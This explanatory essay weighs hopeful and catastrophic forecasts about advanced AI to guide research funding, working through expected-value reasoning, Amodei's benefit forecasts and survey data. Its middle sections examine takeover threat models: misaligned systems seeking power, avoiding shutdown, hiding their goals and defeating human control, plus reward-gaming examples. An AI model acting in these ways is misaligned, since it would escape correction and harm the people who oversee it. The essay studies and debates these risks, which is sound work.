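# How expectations of utopian and catastrophic outcomes from advanced AI should inform research priorities

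## The two accounts and the research choices they bear on

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means systems that match or exceed human ability across most intellectual work. People who study it professionally disagree sharply about where it will lead. Some expect a utopian outcome, in which AI removes most disease, poverty, climate damage and conflict, or does even better. Others expect an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Governments, foundations, companies and individual scientists have to choose which research to fund or do before anyone knows which expectation is right. Their choice depends partly on facts about the technology and about what research can change. It also depends on methods from economics, decision theory and moral philosophy for comparing a tiny change in the chance of something enormous with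 a large change in the chance of something modest.

### The hopeful account and the catastrophic one

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, gave a well-known version of the hopeful account in his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age". He expected "massive prosperity" and a future so bright that no one could do it justice by writing about it now, according to Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024). PC Gamer's *OpenAI's CEO vision of humanity's AI-powered glorious future* lists "fixing the climate" and the discovery of all of physics among the triumphs he expected. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, guessed that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Amodei's hopes also include progress on poverty and peace.

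Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute give the starkest version of the catastrophic account. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call for an immediate halt to the race to build superhuman AI, which they regard as a path to extinction. They claim that people lose control of such a system by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Few researchers are that certain, but the worry is common in the field. In 2023, hundreds of AI scientists signed a letter ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited AI researchers, and the chief executives of the three leading AI companies, according to *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from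 the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

The heads of the companies that promise the utopian outcome have also signed a warning about extinction. The two positions are compatible because the same ability drives both the hope and the fear. Bengio expressed both views in a single answer at a meeting on misinformation held by Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (*Evidence*, 2024, as worded on openparliament.ca). Bengio told the members that nobody can predict the future, and that some of the scenarios researchers debate are "incredibly, fantastically good, and others are terrible". Amodei thinks most people underestimate both how good AI could be and how bad the risks could be. *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's later work on the risks, starts from the same definition of powerful AI as the essay on benefits: a system smarter than a Nobel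 Prize winner across most relevant fields.

People who agree that both outcomes are possible can still fund different research. Bengio concluded that governments should invest in seeing "through this fog" and in avoiding the catastrophic cases. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, drew a different lesson in November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they give their belief that people should stay in control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task) outstrips people. They would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up that control, a line that Constantin (2026) singled out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. But they also call it imperative to keep building smarter systems.

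### Where the joint question comes from

The Global Priorities Institute at the University of Oxford, which ran from 2018 until the end of July 2025, gave academics a place to study how to weigh the two outcomes against each other. It brought together philosophers, economists and psychologists to study how people can do the most good. In its first agenda, *A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, Greaves and MacAskill (2017) wrote for actors with scarce resources and tried to list topics that were important, tractable and/or neglected. AI became a separate subject later, and the institute's philosophers still described it as a new focus area in November 2024.

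The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* uses human extinction as its paradigm of a risk from AI and a utopian world as its paradigm of an opportunity. It also covers many outcomes in between, including AI-enabled dictatorships that last a very long time and improvements in well-being that fall far short of utopia. These improvements could matter more than they seem to, because AI might bring about lock-in, a condition in which some features of a society persist for an extremely long time, and even a small gain adds up over such a period.

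The institute's researchers then describe three positions on how fast AI development should go. Some people want a pause until the risks are better understood. Others doubt that pauses help, and would continue while making systems safe. Accelerationists want the benefits as soon as possible. The researchers ask "How are we to balance risks and opportunities" and leave the question open. But they insist that answering it takes more than a good threat model, which is a rigorous account of how a particular catastrophe might come about and how large it would be. Someone could have a perfectly accurate threat model and still not know whether to work on the threat, because that depends on how much the work would achieve and what else the same effort could do. The researchers also think the case for taking such risks seriously doesn't need longtermism, the view that helping future generations should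 be a key moral priority, since ordinary cost-benefit reasoning might be enough.

The institute's researchers frame balancing as a choice about the pace of a whole technology, but no single funder makes that choice. A foundation with ten million dollars has to take most of the world's AI effort as given and ask what its money would change. The Global Priorities Institute's *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) calls this thinking at the margin: "asking what changes we each can make, given how things are". It goes together with comparative judgement, which means asking what is most important and not only what is important.

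### Terms for comparing research

Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If outcome *i* has probability pᵢ and value vᵢ, then

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

A grant with a 10% chance of producing something worth 50 units, and nothing otherwise, has an expected value of 5. The formula doesn't specify how to value outcomes, so people with different moral views can agree on every probability and still rank research projects differently. 80,000 Hours compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. The second war is about 1% worse for someone who counts only people alive today, but vastly worse for someone who also counts future generations.

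Marginal value is what the next unit of money or effort adds, given what people are already doing. Something can be essential overall and still have low marginal value. In Amodei's example, an air force that has run out of planes gains very little by hiring another pilot, even though it needs pilots to fly.

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the action or technology being judged. For example, Amodei notes that biologists had known since the 1980s that CRISPR was part of the immune system of bacteria, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realise that it could be used for gene editing. If a funder had brought that realisation forward by ten years, the funder's achievement would be ten extra years of gene editing, which is a great deal, but not gene editing itself. Most claims about what AI research will do for medicine need the same correction, since many companies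 and governments already fund that research.

80,000 Hours ranks causes by the size of the problem, its neglectedness (how little people are already doing about it) and its tractability (how much extra effort would help). Its researchers estimate that about $1.6 trillion a year goes to climate finance and probably under $10 billion to preventing worst-case pandemics. They also consider pandemics unusually tractable, since governments could monitor waste water for new pathogens and stockpile protective equipment. This suggests that an extra dollar would do more good elsewhere than on climate change, even if climate change is a large problem.

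The criteria fit together in one product. Write V for the value at stake, p for the probability of getting it, and R for the resources a field already has. Then the value of an extra dollar is

V × (change in p per 1% increase in R) × (percentage increase in R that a dollar buys)

The three factors are size, tractability and neglectedness. Neglectedness matters because a million dollars doubles the funding of a field that has a million but adds only a tenth of one percent to a field that has a billion. Multiplying the factors is a useful check against counting only one, but neglectedness is a proxy for whether good opportunities remain, since people usually take the best ones first. Sometimes a field is small because nobody has an idea worth trying. Its tractability is then close to zero, so the product is small however neglected the field is.

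### Four kinds of research

Capability research makes AI systems more able, whatever people use them for, so it can contribute both to the outcomes people hope for and to the ones they fear. Benefit research tries to bring about good outcomes directly, for instance by using AI to find treatments or clean energy. The two can be hard to separate. Amodei imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs and runs experiments as well as analysing the data, and the same work may produce both a better general model and a better drug-discovery tool.

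Safety research tries to lower the chance or the harm of catastrophic outcomes. Much of it concerns alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend and what is good for people. The Global Priorities Institute lists many strands, including understanding what goes on inside AI models, using weaker systems to oversee the training of stronger ones, and designing agents that won't resist being shut down. Safety research also overlaps with work to make AI more capable, because a method that makes a system follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, which attracts investment in the next, more capable system.

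The remaining kind of research is on institutions and on what a good future would be. Even a world that solved alignment completely could do badly on these questions. Allan Dafoe drew up an early agenda for this research at Oxford in *AI Governance* (2018), which pairs "tremendous" opportunities with risks such as labour displacement and inequality. OpenAI's Strategic Futures team now works on it too. Dean Ball, in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, describes the team's task as working out how to restructure free society so that individual rights survive the arrival of transformative AI. Researchers at the Global Priorities Institute asked which agreements powerful actors should make in advance about sharing AI's benefits, whether humanity should spend a long period reflecting before it settles on a direction, and whether AI systems might come to deserve moral consideration.

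The four kinds get very unequal support. 80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, compared with probably fewer than 10,000 researchers at the frontier of AI. For many other AI-related risks, it estimates that only tens of people work on each. The funding gap is wider, since AI companies have assembled hundreds of billions of dollars to pursue systems beyond human level. These figures are rough, and the field is growing fast. They show how neglected the work is, but not how much another thousand safety researchers would achieve.

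### Why a large stake is not enough

A research project's priority should depend on how much it changes the probability of an outcome, multiplied by the value at stake and divided by the project's cost. A project therefore doesn't deserve priority just because it has some bearing on extinction or utopia, however bad or good those outcomes would be. Suppose two projects cost $10 million each. One aims to prevent an existential catastrophe, and avoiding that is worth 1,000 units. The other aims to develop a treatment for a major disease, which is worth 1 unit.

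| Project | Value at stake | Change in probability | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety project | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| Treatment project | 1 | 5 in 100 | 0.05 |

The treatment project is worth fifty times as much as the safety project, although its stake is a thousandth of the size. The safety project would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by 5 in 100,000 to be worth the same.

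How demanding that reduction is depends on how large the risk is to begin with. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the project has to remove 1 part in 2,000 of the risk, but if the chance is 1%, it has to remove 1 part in 200. Estimates of probability therefore matter because a higher risk leaves more for an effective safety project to remove, though it does not make the project effective.

The comparison can also be reversed if someone else would have funded the treatment project anyway. If there is a 90% chance of that, with the same result, the project's expected gain drops from 0.05 to 0.005, and the safety project needs only a tenth of the effect to match it. If the treatment project also produced more capable general systems, and so raised the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would be 0.1, twice the original gain. A funder who cares about both outcomes has to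 estimate every project's effect on both, whatever the project is called.

Nobody can measure a change of 1 in 10,000 in the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are guesses, some much better grounded than others. It makes sense to start with what each outcome would require of the technology and of society, since a probability means little until the outcome is clear, and then ask how likely each one is. The next questions are how much risk the benefits could justify and what a delay would achieve, and after that how much research is worth paying for. Funders then have to choose between preventing catastrophe and improving the futures in which humanity survives, and decide which work to do now and which to leave to more capable AI. People's hopes and fears already influence how a good deal of money is spent, and any new funder has to take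 that spending into account. The hardest step is dividing a budget among people who look at the same evidence and give very different probabilities.

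## What each account requires to be true

Each account requires several premises to all be true. For the utopian outcome, AI has to make the discoveries, and people then have to test, build, pay for and share them. For extinction through loss of control, somebody has to build a superintelligence with the wrong goals, and everybody else has to fail to stop it. Neither account can be more probable than its least probable premise, so a funder learns more from examining that premise than from how plausible the whole account sounds.

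### How far intelligence goes

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is a good text for testing the hopeful account because it gives reasons and numbers. He assumes a system that can work alone on a task for weeks, direct laboratory equipment through a computer, and run as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. His forecasts cover the 5 to 10 years after such a system exists.

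Amodei then lists what would limit the system. Cells and animals grow at their own speed. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have too few measurements to choose between their many ideas. Some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws, habits, governments and physics also impose limits. Amodei expects AI to find ways around some of these limits over time, for instance by inventing a cell test that replaces an animal test.

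A formula that computer scientists call Amdahl's law gives a feel for how much the limits matter. If AI speeds up a fraction f of a project's time by a factor k and leaves the rest alone, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Suppose a treatment takes ten years to develop, four for discovery and six for everything else. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, the project still takes 6.4 years, which is about 1.6 times as fast overall. Even with instant discovery, it would take six years. Laboratories could run many more projects at once, so the number of new treatments per year might rise tenfold, but the first would still take at least six years to arrive.

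Mathematics has almost no slow part, because a conjecture has an exact statement, a failed attempt uses little more than time and computing, and a computer can check a finished proof without waiting for anything in the outside world. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) in the newsletter Understanding AI. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks.

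No program can certify that a drug will be safe for ten years in a 70-year-old with diabetes, so researchers find out by giving it to people. A peace settlement has no exact statement to check, and the parties change their behaviour in response to whatever a mediator proposes. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. In one of their evaluations, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier AI agents wrote.

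### Disease

The case for high returns to intelligence is strongest in biology. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as gene editing or a new kind of microscope, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few people tend to make these discoveries, often with little money and years after they became possible. Amodei infers that talent is the scarce input and that AI could raise the rate of major discoveries tenfold. The inference is reasonable, but it relies on famous successes, while good ideas that failed for lack of data go unrecorded. Some newer evidence supports it. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reports that Claude has found a molecular machine that may be a new gene-editing mechanism.

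Amodei thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work: the average cancer drug extends life by a few months, so researchers need huge studies to measure the benefit. The statistical reasoning is sound, because the number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the effect. A drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks about a year from start to finish is realistic for drugs that work very well.

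But a smaller trial isn't always shorter. COVID vaccine trials could be quick because many participants caught the virus within months. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's would take years, unless researchers first found an early sign in the body that reliably predicts the disease. Amodei makes the same point about drugs against ageing. A funder who wants faster cures might do more by paying for such predictors, or for laboratory models that match what happens in people, than by funding more candidate drugs, because researchers could then learn sooner whether a drug works.

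The cancer forecast also requires AI to improve on the historical trend as well as speed it up. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have dropped by about 2% a year for decades, and thinks that reductions of 95% or more are possible once AI compresses a century of progress. At 2% a year, death rates would fall by 64% over 50 years and 87% over 100, and would take almost 150 years to fall by 95%.

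Amodei's later statements are bolder. In September 2026 he thought that curing most diseases in 5 to 10 years was possible if people applied AI at every stage of biomedical research and development, according to Sina's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026). By November he was saying, in a video for investors in Anthropic's share offering, that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, called that impossible, according to Constantin's *Can AI cure cancer?* (2026). Drug executives raised a similar objection in Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*, saying that AI cannot bypass development, trials and approvals.

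The timetable is very tight, though it is hard to prove impossible. If testing, approval and distribution together take six years, researchers have to find the treatments by 2030. According to Constantin, Anthropic's founders also tell investors that AI can cut the writing of a trial report from months to minutes, which is useful but does not shorten the waiting. The video also makes bolder claims than the 2024 essay, and a company selling shares has a reason to prefer them. In the essay, Amodei expected that some rare cancers might persist, that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse, and that perhaps half of the health benefits would reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years.

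Getting treatments to everyone also depends partly on discovery. A malaria vaccine that works after a single dose would remove much of the logistics of treating people every time they fall ill. The rest depends on money and institutions. Income per person is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. Amodei is less confident that AI can fix poverty than that it can invent medicines, because intelligence is less effective against corruption and weak governments than it is in medical research.

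### Climate and conflict

Amodei expects AI to improve clean energy, carbon removal and lab-grown meat, which would make limiting climate change far cheaper. After these discoveries, people would still have to build the power stations, get permission for the transmission lines, and replace factories that still work. Someone would also have to pay for carbon removal, because it produces nothing that most people want to buy. Even if AI cut the price to $50 a tonne, removing ten billion tonnes a year would cost $500 billion a year, and each country would prefer that others paid.

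Amodei notes in passing that people usually adopt technologies they can choose for themselves, such as medicines and phones, while the ones that stall, such as nuclear power, tend to need a collective political decision. Much of the work on climate needs such a decision, so a laboratory breakthrough there would change less, and more slowly, than one in medicine. It would still change something, because a cheap solution needs much less political agreement than an expensive one.

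Amodei is far less hopeful about peace than about health, and sees "no strong reason" to believe that AI favours both in the same way. AI can help both sides of a conflict, and it may help autocrats in particular, through propaganda and surveillance. Governments sometimes fight because they misjudge each other's strength or can't tell whether a rival is keeping an agreement, and better analysis or sensors could help with that. But better information would not resolve a dispute between two governments that want the same territory and already understand each other.

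Under Amodei's plan, a coalition of democracies would secure a lead in AI, partly by keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use that lead to gain military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that join. For this to bring peace, the coalition has to win the lead, keep it and use it wisely, and its rivals have to accept the bargain. A rival that expects to fall behind for good has a motive to act before that happens. Amodei calls the triumph of democracy and stability "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". Even in the most favourable account of both, then, the promise to end war is much weaker than the promise to end most disease.

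### How people could lose control

Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is also conditional. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, everyone will die. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. Companies grow AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read its aims off the numbers.
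2. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks makes it pursue goals, but probably not the goals its developers had in mind. Evolution gave people a taste for energy-rich food, and people went on to invent sweeteners without calories.
3. Whatever a superintelligence wanted, it could almost always get more of it by taking the resources that people live on and by making sure that nobody could switch it off.
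4. People would lose the struggle. An amateur who plays a strong chess program can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will do it.
5. Developers get only one real attempt. They can test a system while it is too weak to take over, but they need to know how it will behave once it is strong enough, and by then they can't correct a mistake.

Few researchers dispute the first step. The last step resembles the problem with drugs, since no checker can certify in advance what a system will do in a situation it has never faced. With AI, however, the first failed trial might leave no chance for another. People who reject the conclusion mostly deny that the situation will arise so abruptly. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, expects gradual development in which developers find and fix faults as they go. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain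 a lasting lead. This bears on the fourth step, because a rogue system would then face other systems of similar ability.

The argument depends mostly on its second and third steps, which philosophers have examined most closely in a more cautious version by Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith makes six claims about the years up to 2070: (1) powerful AI agents will become feasible and affordable; (2) people will have strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people; (5) this will grow into the disempowerment of all humanity; and (6) that disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would give the conclusion a 26% chance.

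### Whether capable systems would seek that much power

The third step rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same things, such as money or staying switched on, because these are useful for almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the catastrophic account needs a much stronger claim than its defenders have supported. Power could be useful to many agents without their pursuing it, and they could pursue it without going so far that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it, even with no chance of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about other things.

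Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put the idea on a mathematical footing in 2021, and Thorstad examines their theorem in detail. An agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward R in each, and a factor γ, below 1, discounts each later step. They define the power of a state s as the following average over the rewards the agent might have:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

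V* is the value of the best plan starting from s. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, and the first factor keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues prove that if one state offers a copy of all the options that a second state offers, then at least as many reshufflings of the rewards give the first state more power than the second as give it less. They similarly prove that the best action tends to be one that keeps options open.

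For example, suppose a patient agent can either shut down for good, which is one state, or enter a room where it can settle in either of two states. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three states. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of them, and one of the room's two states has it in the other four, so "most" agents avoid shutdown.

Thorstad replies that avoiding shutdown is much weaker than wanting to disempower humanity. The result also depends on how the designers define the states. If they replaced the single shutdown state with four connected ones, in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep, the same method would favour the sheep states by two to one. A defender could say that a sensible agent would treat the four states as one, but then the original count proves little either. Thorstad's deepest objection is that reshuffling rewards doesn't show what a trained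 system wants. A decent person is unlikely to harm an old lady, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her across the road.

That moves the dispute back to training, where Yudkowsky and Soares had placed it. Thorstad accepts that training goes wrong in small ways. One system, rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. But these were simple systems. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give every living person tumours to find a cancer cure sooner, it refused for the right moral reasons.

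This is the weakest part of Thorstad's critique. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a superintelligence would understand what people want, but deny that understanding would make it care. A system's good answer to an ethics question doesn't settle whether they are right, particularly since Thorstad grants that a misaligned system might have an incentive to hide its goals. Thorstad may also be criticizing a stronger claim than the argument needs. Carlsmith speaks of *some* misaligned systems seeking power, whereas Thorstad asks for a reason to expect it of a wide range of agents. One sufficiently capable system might be enough to cause a catastrophe if the others couldn't or wouldn't stop it.

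Still, Thorstad is right that the theorem isn't enough to support the argument, and right to ask for evidence about real training. The critique leaves the catastrophic premise unproved but doesn't show that it is improbable, and a funder can take a premise seriously without proof. The most informative research would study whether trained systems keep the same goals as they become more capable and gain more opportunity to act on them.

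### The misuse route

People can also cause a catastrophe with an AI system that does exactly what they ask. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, class this as misuse and think one motivated person with AI might do what once took a team of experts and a large budget. This account doesn't rely on instrumental convergence, so Thorstad's objections don't affect it. It does require that someone who wants mass death gets access to the system and past its safeguards, that the AI supplies the expertise they lack, that they carry out the physical work, and that public defences fail.

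The physical work is a real obstacle for attackers, as it is in medicine, because someone still has to run the experiments. But attackers don't need to show that anything is safe, wait for approval or persuade people to accept it, and an infectious disease spreads on its own. The delays that make the hopeful timetable doubtful therefore give less protection against misuse than one might expect. LeCun replies that defenders get AI too, and that countermeasures have always followed new weapons. That may well hold for online persuasion or hacking, where a defence can spread as quickly as an attack, but it is less reassuring for a pandemic, because a vaccine has to go through trials and manufacturing.

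Grey and Segerie distinguish global catastrophes, which affect around a tenth of the world's population but allow humanity to recover, from existential ones, which end its prospects for good. An engineered pandemic could easily be a global catastrophe without being existential, so the argument that one would cause extinction needs a further premise. Misuse by governments could end humanity's prospects without extinction. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries about worldwide totalitarianism enforced by AI, in which nearly everyone might survive but have no say over the future.

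### The pace of institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan reject a premise they find in both accounts, that AI's capabilities determine what happens to society. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects. They argue that many heads of AI companies treat superintelligence as powerful enough to overcome every bottleneck, and that some of the industry's fiercest critics agree and therefore concentrate on slowing the technology down. Other people treat today's institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected both utopian and dystopian visions in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too.

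Kapoor and colleagues start their analysis by finding a bottleneck. If trials hold up new drugs, they then ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing, and how regulators would have to change to accept them. This approach is a good guide for research on AI's benefits. They are a little unfair to Amodei, though, because they link his compressed century to a view that often ignores bottlenecks, while he discusses trials, corruption and public resistance at length. The two sides mainly disagree about how quickly intelligence can get around such obstacles, and neither has a measurement of that.

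Slow institutions are also better evidence against fast cures than against fast harm, because a hospital has to wait for the regulator and a terrorist or an escaped AI system doesn't. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want many layers of defence, of which alignment is only one. They consider society's resilience the most neglected layer. Resilience would help a great deal against a pandemic or an attack on the power grid, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, it wouldn't help there because society couldn't recover.

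### Where the accounts part

Amodei, Yudkowsky and Soares all expect very capable AI. In a January 2026 passage that Lockwood quotes, Amodei wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor without human help. Even Kapoor and colleagues expect rapid progress. They disagree about whether people can control such systems, who those people will be, and how far the gains will spread.

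*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It used a group of language models to break down the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic. When it paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers, 82% of the pairs contradicted each other, compared with 37% on jobs and 26% on human relationships. The guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and seldom about present facts.

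LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on what current systems can do. They differ on how fast new abilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require software that never has a bug. The guests of one podcast are a narrow sample, and the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that persuaded them. But if Koçak and colleagues are right, evidence could in principle settle much of the dispute, at least for onlookers who haven't taken a side.

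Research on those points is valuable whichever account is closer to the truth. A reliable way to tell what an AI system is aiming at would reduce the risk of losing control and let hospitals and laboratories delegate work they otherwise wouldn't dare to. Research on who controls the most capable systems bears on both totalitarianism and whether poor countries get the medicines. Faster trials and spare vaccine factories would bring cures sooner and speed up the response to an engineered pandemic, although they would not protect against a misaligned superintelligence.

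## How likely the outcomes are thought to be

Advanced AI has so far produced neither a utopia nor an existential catastrophe, so nobody can work out the chance of either by counting past cases. Researchers can instead multiply guesses about the probability of each premise, as in Carlsmith's argument, or ask well-informed people for an overall figure. The most useful answers for comparing hopes with fears come from a panel that forecast specific harms and benefits in the summer of 2026, under the same assumptions about how fast AI would progress.

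### A panel that forecast both harms and benefits

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and surveys its members about once a month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they wanted the experts policymakers would be most inclined to consult. They recruited 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also has about 1,400 members of the American public and 60 superforecasters, who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier contests, mostly about geopolitics.

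Experts earn about $167 per survey, plus prizes for accuracy, and the typical expert spends 44 minutes on each one. They take more care than people do over most surveys, although nobody can check forecasts about 2100 in time to reward the accurate ones. In the first three surveys, the four groups of experts gave similar answers, but individuals within each group disagreed widely, so it is hard to predict what someone expects from whether they are an economist or work for an AI company.

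The organisers ask for separate forecasts on many questions under slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can write a good literature review and do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, but it rarely finds new solutions to hard problems. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The scenarios describe what AI can do, but people may be slow to use it.

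The table gives the median expert's forecasts from two Forecasting Research Institute surveys. The catastrophe figures come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and the health figures come from *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
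| The same by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

A catastrophe here means that over a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster AI progress is riskier because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a catastrophe occurred. The median expert also gave a roughly 25% chance that, with rapid progress, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

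The three diseases killed about 2.5 million people in 2023, so the forecasts imply that deaths would fall by 80% with rapid progress and 34% with slow progress. Many forecasters doubted that new treatments would be the main reason, since poverty and weak health systems keep these deaths high. They also expected rich countries to gain more. With rapid progress, the median expert predicted annual growth of 5% in advanced economies in 2050, up from about 2% over the past two decades. The prediction for developing economies was close to 6%, roughly their growth rate in the 2000s.

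Neither set of forecasts covers the most extreme outcomes. A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one. The panel's favourable future is much healthier and richer than the present, but well short of utopia. In it, 500,000 people would still die of the three diseases each year. Forecasters also expected life satisfaction to hardly change. The world average was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and most of the median forecasts for 2040 were around 5.5 or 5.6, however fast AI progressed.

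### Counting expected deaths

Deaths are the one unit in which the panel's forecasts of harm and benefit can be compared directly. Going from slow to rapid progress raises the chance of catastrophe by 2050 from 1% to 5%, or four percentage points. A catastrophe kills at least 10% of people, and the world will have about 9.7 billion of them in 2050. So

expected extra deaths = 0.04 × 0.10 × 9.7 billion ≈ 39 million

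Rapid progress also prevents 1.15 million deaths a year from the three diseases (1.65 million minus 0.5 million). At that rate, preventing 39 million deaths would take about 34 years.

That figure uses the smallest disaster that meets the definition. The cost grows in proportion to the share of people who die in an average catastrophe:

| Average share of people killed | Expected extra deaths | Years of gains on the three diseases |
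|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39 million | 34 |
| 30% | 116 million | 101 |
| 100% | 388 million | 337 |

The estimate of the benefits is also much too low, because it includes only three diseases. Cancer and heart disease kill many times more people, and adding ten years to American life expectancy would be hard without progress on both. If rapid AI progress prevented 3.9 million deaths a year from all causes, a little over three times the number prevented from the three diseases, it would offset 39 million deaths in ten years. Counting years of life instead of deaths would further increase the benefits relative to the harms, since malaria mostly kills small children, who have more years to lose than the average victim of a catastrophe.

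The two figures also cover different periods. The gain of 1.15 million is for 2050 alone, while the risk builds up over all the years until then. The gains would continue after 2050, but the gap in risk would also widen, to eight points by 2100. The comparison doesn't establish that rapid AI would kill more people than it saves. That depends mostly on how many people a catastrophe would kill beyond the first tenth and how much AI would reduce deaths from the most common causes, neither of which the panel forecast.

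### Why the gap between scenarios is not an effect

When forecasters imagine rapid AI progress by 2030, they may also imagine conditions that would probably come with it, such as a race between governments or weaker regulation. Those conditions could raise the risk by themselves, so it would be a mistake to treat the four points as the harm done by speeding AI up. The same problem applies to the benefits, because poor countries in a world with rapid AI may also have better clinics for other reasons. A funder who made AI slightly faster or slower would change only some of these conditions, and no single funder can move the world from one scenario to the other.

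Subtracting one median from another can also misrepresent what individual forecasters think. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 0%, 1% and 20% under slow progress, and at 5%, 1% and 20%, in the same order, under rapid progress. The median rises from 1% to 5%, yet two of the three think speed makes no difference. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem when it estimated how much of all catastrophic risk comes from AI. It divided each expert's figure for AI by the same expert's figure for all causes, then took the median of the results, which was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow.

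A single overall probability would also require the chance of each scenario. If r is the chance of rapid progress and all other futures were as safe as the slow one, the risk of catastrophe by 2100 would be

r × 10% + (1 − r) × 2%

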